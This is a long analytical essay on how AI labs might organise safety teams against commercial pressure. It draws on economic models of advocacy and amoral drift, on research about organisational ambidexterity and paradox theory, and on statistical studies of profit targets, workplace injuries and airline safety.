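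One danger of advocacy is that advocates have no reason to share evidence that helps the other side. Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, examine a related problem, in which advisers want the same outcome as the decision maker but start with different beliefs. Advisers who disagree more have a stronger incentive to gather information but reveal less of it, and the best adviser still disagrees somewhat. On that reasoning, a chief executive should want a head of safety who is the more worried of the two, but not so worried as to hide reassuring results.

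Beniers and colleagues show that when two advocates search at the same time, an early discovery by one discourages the other, and the organisation has to pay extra to keep both working. It can avoid some of that expense by letting them search in turn, as when spending ministries propose budgets before a finance ministry looks for cuts. In a lab, the developers could first present the case for release. The safety team would then look for reasons to object, and its reward would depend partly on how strong the developers' case was. Searching in turn makes the decision slower or the search less thorough.

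These models probably understate how much researchers care about the truth and their reputations. Colleagues can often recognise a good investigation even when it changes nothing. But reputation is a weaker incentive when tests are confidential, because few people outside the lab will read the results.

### Amoral drift

Rewards inside a company depend partly on what its owners want. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) describes "amoral drift", in which market pressure can make a company harm outsiders even when most of its owners would prefer that it didn't.

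They describe a company that can make $100 of profit cleanly or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. The dirty option leaves society $10 worse off overall. A shareholder who weighs the damage at more than five-sixths of its full amount would vote for the clean option. But suppose a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the whole company and plans to pay slightly less to buy out anyone who refuses. Small shareholders know their own few shares won't decide the outcome, so they don't feel responsible for it and sell. The bidder then chooses the dirty option and gains $30.

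A well-meaning bidder can't profitably do the reverse, so the process drifts in one direction. The bidder would have to pay $150 for the dirty company and would then earn only $100 from it.

Hart and Zingales stress that such takeovers have mostly ended in the United States, because courts have restricted them and company defences now effectively force a vote. They think some drift may continue because directors wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise the share price. A founder can resist by keeping special voting shares, giving a large stake to a charitable foundation or letting shareholders vote on policy. Hart and Zingales are more doubtful about a written mission, because courts rarely overrule a board's business judgement. They also wonder how well benefit corporations, which resemble Anthropic's legal form, will work.

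*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, adapts the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had limited the power of ordinary shareholders, but they gave shares to staff and suppliers of computing power, whom they could not easily replace. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". A share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so its staff stood to lose a lot from a decision that lowered the company's value. In November 2023 the board had dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, then reversed the decision within days after staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

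The chapter presents this as a possible explanation and describes its account of motives as speculation. Staff may have trusted Altman or thought the board had behaved badly. Still, shares create a problem for the separate rewards that the multitask model recommends, because a safety researcher who owns part of the company also receives a reward for capability.

A lab could instead award shares based on whether it meets safety goals, which would raise b2 in the worked example. According to the chapter, whoever measured safety would then have great influence over pay. Such awards also usually run for three years, but some of the harm might appear decades later, and few recruits would accept awards that ran much longer.

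Market pressure does not always work against a social purpose. In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), Hart and Zingales report that some shareholders have pushed companies to take actions that may lower their market value.

### Whether the race decides everything

Competition between labs may matter more than how each lab is designed internally. Suppose two labs each gain 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Whatever its rival does, each lab gains 1 more by racing, so both race and end up with 2. If this prisoner's dilemma describes the AI industry, a lab with a strong safety team and thoughtful leaders will either behave like its rivals or fall behind them, and its internal design will hardly affect the outcome.

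Many people inside the labs accept a version of this argument. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to support an international framework able to slow AI development. The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from stepping back alone. In June, Anthropic had become the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Altman said that OpenAI had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down and had helped shape the petition's wording.

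The petition shows that insiders feel the pressure, but this is also convenient for them, because it gives each lab an excuse not to act alone. The petition also fits poorly with the superstakeholder argument, since employees with valuable shares asked for a slowdown that could reduce their value. But a joint slowdown would not put their own company behind its rivals, so they may have had less to lose than from a unilateral one.

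A joint slowdown also faces large obstacles. Axios put the share of the American stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%. It also reported fears that China would take the lead if American labs stopped, and an agreement between three or four companies would not remove those fears.

The dilemma depends on the numbers. If a lab that raced alone gained only 2.5, because haste led to accidents and public anger, it would do better to slow down whenever its rival did. Each lab would then need assurance that the others were slowing too, but it would have no reason to cheat. Verification might be enough, without heavy penalties. Haste did set OpenAI back when it paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. But that is a small loss compared with a lead of several months, so the original numbers may be closer to the truth.

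Hart and Zingales question the assumption that competition always drives out good behaviour. Suppose a company in a competitive market can make 10 million units for $6 each with a dirty process or $8 each with a clean one. At a price of $10, choosing the clean process means giving up $20 million in profit. If competition pushes the price down to $7, the dirty process earns only $10 million, and a clean company would close rather than produce at a loss. Tighter competition has therefore halved the profit the company gives up by avoiding the dirty process, from $20 million to $10 million.

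But at $7, acting cleanly means leaving the industry. A lab that left would stop causing harm itself, but its customers might move to a less careful rival. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway, but don't answer. Amodei's argument for staying at the front is partly an answer to that question, since a lab that leaves can no longer influence its rivals.

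Lab leaders still have discretion despite the race. Only a few companies can build frontier models, their products differ, and customers do not all switch on the day a rival improves. Anthropic's training delay and OpenAI's pause both show that a lab can stop some work without waiting for an agreement. These examples show that a lab can withstand a delay of some weeks, but they don't show that it could withstand a delay of a year.

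Leaders also decide many things that don't affect the release date, such as who sees the test results and whether the safety team can speak to the board. They can also support rules that would bind every lab. If competition decided everything, labs under similar pressure should treat safety similarly. Lasting differences between them would be evidence that leaders have discretion, provided the differences affected decisions as well as published policies.

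### Where the economic models and paradox theory disagree

A change in pay may not show which of these explanations is right. If k is positive, Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect a bigger bonus for capability to reduce safety work, even among people who sincerely accept both goals. Paradox theorists could agree, because Berti and colleagues count performance measures among the ways a concern acquires authority, so a new bonus might matter in their account too.

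A more informative test would change the leaders' attitude and leave the rewards alone. For example, a new chief executive could tell staff that the conflict between safety and capability is permanent and ask them to look for ways to serve both goals, without changing bonuses, budgets or launch criteria. In the multitask model, this would have no effect. If Smith and Lewis are right, the lab should gradually do better on both goals. An economist might object that the chief executive's approval is itself a reward, so a researcher would have to list what counts as a reward before looking at the results.

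The theories also lead to different advice about who should run a safety team. Paradox theorists value leaders who can keep both demands in mind. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, asking one person to argue both sides can weaken the search for evidence. The advocates model would gain support if safety teams with openly partisan heads found more serious faults before release than teams whose heads are also responsible for launches. If they found more faults but the lab acted on fewer of them because developers had stopped listening, that would look more like the splitting Lewis described.

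Amoral drift should run mostly one way over several years, while paradox theorists expect neglected goals to return. A recovery of safety work after an accident that hurts the lab would not distinguish the two accounts, because even a purely selfish company would then have a reason to spend more on safety. Cases in which only outsiders suffer are a better test. If safety regains influence in those cases without new laws, lawsuits or lost customers, the recovery would be harder to explain with the economic models.

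Executives who say that rivals leave them no choice may be describing a prisoner's dilemma accurately, or they may be projecting, which is one of Lewis's six defences. A change in competition offers another way to test this. Suppose a lab gains a comfortable lead, or governments make every lab pause for the same three months. If rivals were the main obstacle to safety work, labs should spend much of the extra time on it, whatever their internal design. If some labs do so and others prepare a bigger training run, competition was only part of the obstacle.

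## Experiments and surveys on separating and joining opposed work

Companies outside AI have long faced a choice much like the one labs face over their safety teams. They have to explore new business while exploiting their existing business. O'Reilly and Tushman (2008), in *Ambidexterity as a dynamic capability*, quote the organisation theorist James March, who predicted that established companies "will always specialize in exploitation". The returns to exploration are less certain and take longer to arrive, so exploration needs protection, as does safety work in a lab, for much the same reason.

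Researchers have compared several ways of protecting exploration. Most of their evidence comes from surveys of managers, and all of it comes from companies where both goals were commercial.

### Three designs

O'Reilly and Tushman are the best-known advocates of separate units under a shared senior team. One of their main examples in *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004) is USA Today, whose publisher, Tom Curley, started an online news service in 1995. The service had its own floor, its own incentives and staff from outside the newspaper. By the end of the decade it was making a small profit but growing slowly. The newspaper's executives saw it as a competitor and shared little with it, so it ran short of money and began to lose talented people.

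The head of the online service wanted it to separate completely from the newspaper, but Curley decided that it needed closer ties. The service kept its own staff and culture, but from 2000 the heads of print, online and television met daily to share stories, and executives' bonuses came to depend on growth across all three. Curley also dismissed executives who did not support the plan, and 40% of the executive team left. In this design, separation protects new work from old habits, while the senior team makes sure the new unit still gets money and expertise.

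Under contextual ambidexterity, individuals decide how to divide their effort. Birkinshaw and Gibson (2004), in *Building Ambidexterity Into an Organization*, describe an operations manager at a coffee and tea distributor in France who ran the plant four days a week. On the fifth day he developed an electronic module that warned of faults in vending machines, and managers in several other countries later adopted it. Birkinshaw and Gibson think people behave like this when their superiors combine demanding standards with support and trust. High demands without support lead to burnout, and support without demands leads to what they call a "country club", where people enjoy their work but rarely do their best.

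Alternation over time is the oldest of the three designs. Robert Duncan, who introduced the term "organizational ambidexterity" in 1976, proposed that a company use a loose structure to develop an innovation and a stricter one to implement it. O'Reilly and Tushman objected in 2008 that this works only if markets change slowly enough for a company to reorganise between phases.

A company can also combine the designs. Birkinshaw and Gibson recommend separating a new project only temporarily, to give it room to start, and returning it to the main organisation as soon as possible. Some units stay separate for much longer. The coffee brand Nespresso, for example, remained a fully autonomous part of Nestlé for more than two decades (Raisch, Birkinshaw and colleagues, 2009, *Organizational Ambidexterity*).

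### Thirty-five attempts at a breakthrough

For their 2004 article, O'Reilly and Tushman examined 35 attempts to launch breakthrough products or services. The attempts took place in 15 business units across nine industries, and the companies had organised them in four ways:

| Design | Projects | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Inside existing departments | 7 | about a quarter |
| Cross-functional team outside the normal hierarchy | 9 | none |
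| Independent team without senior support | 4 | none |
| Separate unit under the senior team | 15 | more than 90% |

These percentages work out to about 14 successes in 15 for separate units under a senior team and about two in 20 for all the other designs combined. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The existing business also held steady or improved in almost every case with a separate unit under the senior team, but often declined under the other designs. The one exception to the pattern was that existing departments did just as well when the new product was a direct substitute for an old one.

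Companies did not assign these designs at random. Executives may have given a separate unit and a link to the senior team to projects they already believed in, in which case the design partly reflected their commitment. O'Reilly and Tushman partly address this problem by looking at companies that changed design along the way. Eight projects moved to a separate unit under the senior team, and seven of them improved substantially. Three projects moved away from that design, and two of them got substantially worse.

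But companies tend to reorganise a project when it is doing badly, and some of those projects would have recovered anyway. They also tend to make other changes at the same time. USA Today changed the head of its online service, much of its executive team and its bonus scheme, so we can't tell from its recovery which change mattered.

The definition of success was also loose. A project could count as a success if it did well commercially or if the company used what it had learned from it. O'Reilly and Tushman, who judged the results, had championed the winning design since the 1990s. They also studied only businesses that were still operating, so a company that had tried to do both kinds of work and gone bankrupt could not appear in the sample. This may make combining the two look safer than it is.

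For labs, the most relevant row in the table is the one for independent teams without senior support, because these teams resemble a safety team that publishes papers but has no say in decisions. All the teams in that row failed, but there were only four.

### Does separation help by itself?

A larger survey better tests whether separation needs integration. For *Structural Differentiation and Ambidexterity*, Jansen, Tempelaar and colleagues (2009) wrote to the executive directors of 4,000 randomly chosen private firms in 2005. They asked how far each firm separated different kinds of work and how it joined them. A year later, they asked those who had replied a second set of questions, about their firms' innovation, and got 230 usable pairs of answers.

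Directors rated statements on a seven-point scale. One statement about exploration was that the firm commercialised products completely new to it, and one about exploitation was that it often made small adjustments to existing products. Jansen and colleagues added the two scores to measure ambidexterity. They measured four ways of joining separate units:

- shared rewards, meaning that senior managers' bonuses depended on the whole firm's results
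- cohesion, meaning that senior managers got along and supported each other
- cross-functional links, such as job rotation and temporary working groups
- informal contact, meaning that employees found it easy to talk to anyone, regardless of department or rank.

Firms with more separation were more ambidextrous. An increase of one standard deviation in separation went with an increase of 0.23 standard deviations in ambidexterity. When Jansen and colleagues added the four measures of integration to the analysis, the standardised coefficient for separation fell from 0.23 to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that separation works indirectly, through cross-functional links and a cohesive senior team.

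Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Separation had a coefficient of 0.32 with cross-functional links, and those links had a coefficient of 0.15 with ambidexterity. Multiplying the two gives the part of the association that runs through cross-functional links:

0.32 × 0.15 ≈ 0.05.

The same calculation gives 0.03 for cohesion and about 0.02 each for shared rewards and informal contact. Together the four routes account for about half of the original association (0.12 of 0.23), and the two that Jansen and colleagues emphasise account for about a third. The other half remains after taking integration into account, but 230 firms are too few to show whether it is real.

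The survey also tested whether separation helped more in firms with stronger integration, and found no significant sign that it did. Advocates of separate units say that such units fail unless a senior team connects them, which implies that separation should help a well-integrated firm more than a fragmented one. The result is only weak evidence against them, because a survey of this size can easily miss such a difference.

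The same director supplied both sets of answers, which is a more basic problem. A director who thinks highly of the firm may report good cooperation one year and plenty of innovation the next, whatever the truth. Jansen and colleagues reduced this risk by waiting a year between surveys and by questioning extra managers at some of the firms, who largely agreed with the directors. But they measured innovation only in the second survey, so they can't rule out that ambidexterity came before separation. Firms that already did both kinds of work may have created separate units because they had more to organise.

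### Shared rewards and cohesion at the top

An earlier study by some of the same researchers avoided relying on a single respondent. *Senior Team Attributes and Organizational Ambidexterity* (Jansen, George and colleagues, 2008) surveyed Dutch branches of a large European financial company. Each branch had its own board and considerable freedom over its products. In 89 branches, the executive director rated innovation, and 305 other senior managers described the senior team and the director's leadership style.

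Branches whose senior managers shared a vision were more ambidextrous, and so were branches that rewarded senior managers for collective results. Cohesion made no clear difference on average. It seemed to help only under "transformational" directors, who inspire their staff, question assumptions and coach them individually. Shared rewards were less useful under such directors.

The two studies therefore disagree about both shared rewards and cohesion:

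| | 89 bank branches (2008) | 230 firms (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Who described the senior team | other senior managers | the executive director |
| Who rated innovation | the executive director | the same executive director |
| Shared rewards: simple correlation with ambidexterity | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Shared rewards: after allowing for other factors | positive | no clear association |
| Cohesion: simple correlation with ambidexterity | 0.32 | 0.27 |
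| Cohesion: after allowing for other factors | no clear association on average | positive |

In both studies, firms or branches with more of either quality were more ambidextrous. The results differ only when the researchers estimate separate effects for qualities that tend to occur together. In the bank, for instance, cohesive teams usually had a shared vision as well (a correlation of 0.51), and the analysis attributed the effect to vision. The 2009 survey didn't measure vision, so some of the effect it attributed to cohesion may have been due to vision.

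In the bank study, Jansen and colleagues multiplied the exploration and exploitation scores, then repeated the analysis with the scores added instead. They describe the results as similar, but the figure they print for cohesion under a transformational director is positive in the first analysis and negative in the second. Either this is a misprint or the finding depends on whether the scores are multiplied or added.

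The bank study has a stronger set of respondents, while the 2009 survey covers a wider range of firms. Neither gives a lab much reason to favor shared rewards or cohesion over the other. Both suggest that relations among senior managers matter, at least when those managers all want the company to sell more.

### Leaving the choice to individuals

The main evidence for contextual ambidexterity comes from Gibson and Birkinshaw's *The Antecedents, Consequences, and Mediating Role of Organizational Ambidexterity* (2004), which draws on data from 4,195 people in 41 business units. They measured alignment, or how well a unit's activities work together towards its present goals, and adaptability, or how quickly it can change. Units that combined demanding standards with support and trust were better at both, and units that were better at both performed better. Having thousands of respondents makes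 the description of each unit more reliable, but the comparison still covers only 41 units. The survey also can't rule out that success comes first, since managers of a profitable unit may find it easier to be supportive and trusting.

Birkinshaw and Gibson also found that people lower in the hierarchy viewed their companies less favorably. In weaker companies, front-line employees rated conditions an average of 1.5 points lower than top managers did on a seven-point scale. In the stronger and more ambidextrous companies, the gap was usually half a point or less. The researchers call this "the erosion effect" and attribute it to poor communication, though top managers may have overrated their own work. This is another reason to be cautious about the 2009 survey, in which executive directors supplied nearly all the answers.

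Front-line managers may also have more influence than the standard designs allow for. Zimmermann, Raisch and Cardinal (2017), in *Managing Persistent Tensions on the Frontline*, studied ten innovation projects at three multinational companies and interviewed 51 people. Seven of the projects combined exploration with exploitation. Interviewees thought senior managers' original choice of structure mattered far less than what project managers did afterwards. In the successful projects, managers tended to compensate for the formal structure. Those inside an existing department obtained more freedom to set their own goals, and those in a separate unit accepted closer control by the main business.

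Zimmermann and colleagues studied ten projects without random assignment, so they can suggest this explanation but can't confirm it. It does fit the German survey Hill describes, in which different arrangements largely substituted for one another.

Critics of contextual ambidexterity doubt that one person can do both kinds of work well. Raisch and colleagues summarise the objection that people bring the same experience, values and skills to both tasks, so they struggle to explore anything really unfamiliar. In a lab, the engineer who trained a model would bring the same blind spots to testing it.

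### Whether doing both pays

Raisch and colleagues report that large surveys generally find better performance in ambidextrous firms. In their 2008 article, O'Reilly and Tushman counted more than 40 studies of ambidexterity and concluded that senior teams can make it work. But they also cite Ebben and Johnson's study of 300 small companies, in which firms that pursued both efficiency and flexibility did worse than firms that concentrated on one.

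Survival bias probably makes the surveys too favourable to trying to do both, because only firms still in business can respond. If trying to do both makes some firms very successful and ruins others, researchers will see mostly the successes.

Most of this research also uses innovation, sales or overall performance as the outcome. A company could do well on all three while causing serious harm to people who never bought its products.

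### Teaching people to accept contradictions

Paradox theorists expect people who accept a lasting tension to handle it better than people who try to make it go away. Miron-Spektor, Gino and Argote (2011), in *Paradoxical frames and creative sparks*, tested part of this idea in four laboratory experiments. They prompted some participants to adopt "paradoxical frames", ways of thinking that encourage people to recognise and embrace contradictions. These participants did better on creativity tasks. The researchers dropped two earlier experiments before publication because neither had a comparison group thinking about both creativity and efficiency. Without one, they could not rule out that simply thinking about two goals makes people more creative.

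These results now need extra caution. *Data Falsificada (Part 3)* (2023), on the research blog Data Colada, is part of a series detailing evidence of fraud in four other papers that Francesca Gino co-authored. The series did not cover the 2011 experiments, but in a statement for Many Co-Authors' *Living #111* (2023), a record of where the data came from, Miron-Spektor and Argote confirm that Gino helped collect the data for all four. They have the original data for only one experiment and worked from compiled datasets for the other three. They say they had no reason to suspect a problem and that they reran the analyses and got the published results, though rerunning an analysis can reveal only mistakes in the calculations, not faults in the data.

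New data are therefore more reassuring. *Middle Ground Approach to Paradox* (Leung, Liou and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments with different participants. According to Miron-Spektor and Argote, paradoxical frames again made people more creative, in both Western and East Asian samples. A sense of conflict helped only people who were not inclined to look for a middle ground. Miron-Spektor also worked on this project, so it was not a fully independent replication.

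In 2018, Miron-Spektor and other colleagues published surveys measuring people's natural "paradox mindset", meaning how readily a person accepts contradictory demands. Miron-Spektor and Argote say that research on this mindset has found similar benefits for the creativity of individuals and teams. Surveys don't establish whether the mindset causes these benefits, though, because people whose work is going well may find contradictions easier to accept.

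Accepting a contradiction seems to be only a first step for teams. Miron-Spektor, Emich and colleagues (2022), in *Conceiving opposites together*, found that teams became more creative when members worked through their tensions together and developed each other's ideas. But contradictions can also produce anxiety, defensiveness and a retreat to old ways of working, according to earlier research cited in *Creative Sparks or Paralysis Traps?*

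More creativity in safety work would help a lab. Someone might invent a test that takes an hour instead of a week, which would benefit both safety and capability. But the experimenters measured how original people's ideas were, not whether people would give up a reward to protect a stranger. Creativity might help an executive make a risky model safe, or it might help them justify releasing it unchanged.

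### What carries over to a lab

Exploration and exploitation both earn money eventually. Curley could tolerate slow growth at the online service because it might one day support the whole company, and any executive who cared about the next ten years had a selfish reason to agree. Some safety work is also a fairly ordinary investment. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous requests can let a lab release a model it would otherwise have to hold back. But safety staff may also advise the lab never to release a profitable model, to protect people who may not be customers, and that advice may never pay for itself.

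The usual measures of ambidexterity can't detect this problem. Suppose a researcher replaced exploration and exploitation with capability and safety and scored each from 1 to 7. Adding the scores, as in the 2009 method, would give 10 both for a lab with 7 for capability and 3 for safety and for a lab with 5 for each. Multiplying them, as in the bank study, would give 21 and 25, which penalises the imbalance only slightly. Absorption could increase without changing either score, because a lab might do plenty of safety work and still never act on an unwelcome result.

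The advice against isolating a unit should also apply to AI labs. USA Today's online service ran short of money and support because the people who controlled both had no reason to share them, and the same could happen to a safety team. Birkinshaw and Gibson describe a similar problem with corporate venture units at British Airways and other large companies during the dot-com boom. Most of those units lacked close ties to the core business and became irrelevant to the company's strategy. The risk of losing influence this way is greater for a safety team, which sometimes advises against making money, than for a venture unit that might have made some.

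Cross-functional links such as job rotation and joint working groups should also help, because testers need to know how developers built a model, and these links would give them some of that knowledge. But links alone don't give anyone the power to stop a release. An exploratory unit mostly needs resources from the senior team, whereas a safety team also needs the senior team, or someone above it, to act on bad news.

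Shared rewards are much less likely to transfer to AI labs. At USA Today, a bonus for growth across print, online and television gave newspaper executives a reason to help the website. In a lab, a similar bonus would recreate the problem of the launch bonus by rewarding the head of safety for approving releases.

Cohesion and shared vision could even be harmful. Jansen and colleagues measured cohesion partly with the statement that senior managers are "quick to defend each other from criticism by outsiders". This is not clearly a good trait in a company whose outside critics may be right about a danger. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013), O'Reilly thinks a leader must "make sure that everybody is singing off the same hymnal". A chief executive who followed this advice as Curley did might dismiss the people most willing to oppose a launch.

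Defenders of the design could reply that senior managers need to agree only that both goals are important, and can still argue about each decision. That reading is reasonable and would suit a lab well, but it is hard to apply because an executive who keeps objecting to launches can look like someone who rejects the company's vision. A broad mission statement doesn't help much. One of O'Reilly and Tushman's companies, the contact lens maker Ciba Vision, united its old and new businesses under the slogan "Healthy Eyes for Life". Everyone in a lab could support an equally broad slogan about beneficial AI and still disagree about whether to release a particular model.

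Zimmermann and colleagues' finding about separate units also may not apply to safety teams. The managers of a separate innovation project could accept close control by the main business because both wanted the project to succeed commercially. But if the people responsible for launches set a safety team's targets, they could steer the team away from the tests most likely to delay a launch.

Contextual ambidexterity suits safety work that improves a product. An engineer who spends one day a week making a model harder to misuse is in much the same position as the French operations manager, and colleagues may be grateful for the result. The comparison fails if the engineer spends that day looking for reasons to delay the team's own release, because that work goes against the interests of close colleagues. Support and trust from managers would make it easier to speak up, but they would not remove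 this conflict.

The advice to reabsorb separate units depends on the same distinction. A new safeguard can move to the product team once it works reliably, just as a successful new business can join the rest of its company. Independent testing never reaches that stage, because every new model renews the conflict between finding faults and meeting the release date. OpenAI's decision to place safety work inside its research organisation could therefore be sound for some of that work and risky for the rest.

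Alternation has a different weakness in a lab. A company that explores too late loses customers and bears most of that loss itself, but a lab that turns to safety too late may already have released a model that harms other people, and it can't take back weights it has published. Duncan's original version is safer because it alternates between phases of a single project. A lab could develop a model quickly under a loose structure and then apply strict rules to testing and release. That would protect people only if the testers could send the model back to the developers and the lab did not shorten testing whenever development ran late.

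The erosion effect may be the most useful finding for studying labs, because it doesn't depend on what the two goals are. A researcher could, for example, ask both a lab's chief executive and its testers whether a bad test result would delay the next launch. If the chief executive was confident that it would and the testers were doubtful, the testers' answers would probably deserve more weight, because they would have to deliver the bad result.

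## Statistical studies of safety against profit and of competing mandates

The managers in those surveys were balancing two commercial goals, and researchers mostly relied on the managers' own judgement of how well they did it. Other researchers have studied organisations where one of the goals is safety or regulation, and several of them instead counted accidents, injuries or aircraft sales. Their results bear on when companies put profit ahead of safety, and on whether neglecting safety eventually harms the company, as paradox theory implies.

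### Airlines that miss their profit targets

Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve of the business school INSEAD studied what airlines do with their aircraft after an accident. They describe the research, published in 2019, in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*. An airline can make its fleet safer by replacing a suspect model, but it may have to sell the old planes at a discount and pay a premium for new ones.

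Gaba and Greve combined worldwide fleet records with records of accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. More profitable airlines reacted less to these accidents, although they could best afford to replace planes. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after such an accident, and those with high profits by 29%. Among airlines with below-average records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell. Less profitable airlines were also more willing to sell when media coverage of a model was most negative.

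The researchers argue that managers who miss their profit target start to worry about the company's survival and prioritize whichever goal seems more important to it. For a weak airline that goal is safety, because another crash could put it out of business, while a prosperous airline could probably survive the scandal.

This evidence is about how airlines react to accidents. Selling a plane doesn't necessarily make flying safer, since another airline may buy it. A struggling airline may also sell planes after an accident because it needs cash or expects fewer passengers.

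Peter Madsen, a management scholar at Brigham Young University, studied data on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accident risk was highest when an airline was very close to its financial target. The risk fell by 7% for every 10% that results deviated from the target in either direction. If that effect compounds, an airline 30% above or below its target would be about 20% less likely to have an accident than one exactly on it (0.93³ ≈ 0.80).

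Madsen cites evidence that people unknowingly take risks to reach goals, and he doubts that anyone consciously decides to cut safety spending to reach a target. His data covered 915 accidents, from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane, and he found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

The pattern could also explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether safety rises or falls with profits. If risk peaks near the profit target, researchers would find that it rises with profits among airlines below their targets and falls with profits among airlines above them. But Madsen could not assign profits to airlines at random, and the risks were tiny. By one estimate he cites, someone who flew within the United States every day would fly for an average of 36,000 years before being in a fatal crash.

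### Whether both airline studies can be right

The two studies are compatible because Madsen counted how often accidents happen, while Gaba and Greve looked at what senior managers do afterwards. Greve explains in INSEAD's *Less profitable airlines are more safety conscious than highly profitable ones* that senior managers decide on aircraft sales knowing what another accident could do to the company. Lower-level managers may cut costs without seeing the effect on safety, and the company's survival is not their responsibility. Senior managers may even suspect this and replace aircraft to compensate.

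An airline slightly below its target could therefore have more accidents because its staff are hurrying, and also respond to each accident more strongly than a richer rival would. When an airline is far below its target, the findings of the two studies both favour safety, together suggesting fewer accidents and a strong response to any that occur.

Gaba and Greve accept earlier evidence that airlines become less safe when profits are low, but Madsen found that airlines doing much worse than usual were among the safest. This conflict is harder to resolve, though part of the explanation may be that low profits differ from missed targets. Madsen compares an airline with its own recent past, so one that always earns very little can be exactly on target.

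A chief executive's announcement of a training pause after an incident is a lab's equivalent of selling aircraft. Even a sincere announcement may reveal little about the pressure on testers in the week before a launch.

### Earnings forecasts and injuries

Madsen expected his result to apply to other industries, and Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found something similar in a much broader group of companies. The profit targets in their study were the forecasts that stock analysts publish. Missing one can hurt a company badly. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel note that eBay's shares fell 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent.

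*Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), an article reposted by MEC&F Expert Engineers, reports a study that matched company accounts with injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American regulator of workplace safety. The sample contained 35,350 yearly records from the workplaces of 868 firms and excluded financial firms and regulated industries.

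About one worker in 24 was injured in firms that met or just beat their forecasts, according to OHS Insider, compared with one in 27 in firms that missed or comfortably beat them. That is a difference of about 12%. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at between 5% and 15% after allowing for other characteristics of the firms.

Injuries in the firms that only just reached their forecasts were accompanied by cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight, and by higher output per employee, which suggests that people were working faster or longer. Caskey and Ozel infer the cuts to safety from the cuts to discretionary spending as a whole, so that part of the explanation is less certain. A boom in business probably doesn't explain the injuries, because firms that comfortably beat their forecasts would presumably have been busiest, and they had fewer injuries.

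The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and in firms with many government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record. In each case, someone other than the safety staff gave managers a reason to keep injuries in mind.

Outside attention can also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* presents evidence that firms followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, especially where internal governance is weak or few workers belong to unions. It also finds that managers of those firms were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. So analysts seem to put pressure on firms through their forecasts but offset some of it by monitoring them. A lab with close outside observers might likewise be safer overall and still cut corners just before a deadline.

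### Whether unsafe companies fail

If neglecting safety eventually damaged the company, market pressure would correct the problem. Pagell and colleagues (2020), in *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, tested this with records of more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon and found that safer organisations did not last as long. According to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*, most of the team had expected safer organisations to last longer because they would attract and keep better staff.

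The records ran from 1989 to 2014. Pagell and colleagues measured safety by "disabling claims", which workers file after an injury that keeps them off work for at least three days or is likely to disable them permanently. Organisations with claims survived up to 56% longer than organisations without any. The study did not count a change of owner as a failure.

Rosbach (2020) reports in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* that the advantage was greatest for large, old companies, which can best afford to protect their workers. For companies with more than 100 employees, it lasted until claims passed about $9 million in a quarter, which almost never happens. Companies with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims, and high claims costs were more likely to harm small, young or fast-growing companies.

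One objection is that organisations that last longer have more time to collect claims. Suppose every organisation has a 10% chance of an injury claim each year and injuries have no effect on survival. An organisation that closes after two years has a 19% chance of ever recording a claim (1 − 0.9²), and one that lasts 20 years has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰). Anyone who only compared organisations with and without claims would wrongly conclude that injuries help organisations survive.

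The standard remedy is to update each organisation's claims record over time. In each quarter, the researcher compares organisations that have had a claim by then with similar ones that have not, and checks which close next. Pagell and colleagues cite technical papers on this kind of analysis and on the related problem of organisations that already existed when the data began. Their $9 million threshold also suggests that they tracked claims quarter by quarter. These are good signs that they dealt with the problem, though the citations don't prove that they applied the method to the 56% figure. Neither university's summary covers this.

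Pagell and colleagues also controlled for industry, growth, staff turnover, output per worker and the state of the economy over time, some through indirect measures. Another bias could still remain, because a company that is winding down gives its workers less to do and so may have fewer injuries shortly before it closes. The researchers couldn't tell from their data why organisations with claims lasted longer.

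Evidence from random inspections is more encouraging. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces that the regulator had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% (plausible range about 2% to 18%) and the cost of injuries by 26%. They found no evidence of harm to sales, employment, credit ratings or survival.

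The same three researchers later studied 13,251 of the country's most hazardous workplaces, which OSHA had entered in an inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports a 3% fall in serious injuries at workplaces the lottery selected, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Selection again had no significant effect on business results.

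Random selection makes these studies better evidence of cause and effect than the Oregon records. But inspections brought only modest improvements, and a company could afford those and still find it too expensive to prevent nearly every injury. The Oregon result is therefore fairly good evidence that most companies can survive for decades despite injuries, but only weak evidence that injuries help them survive.

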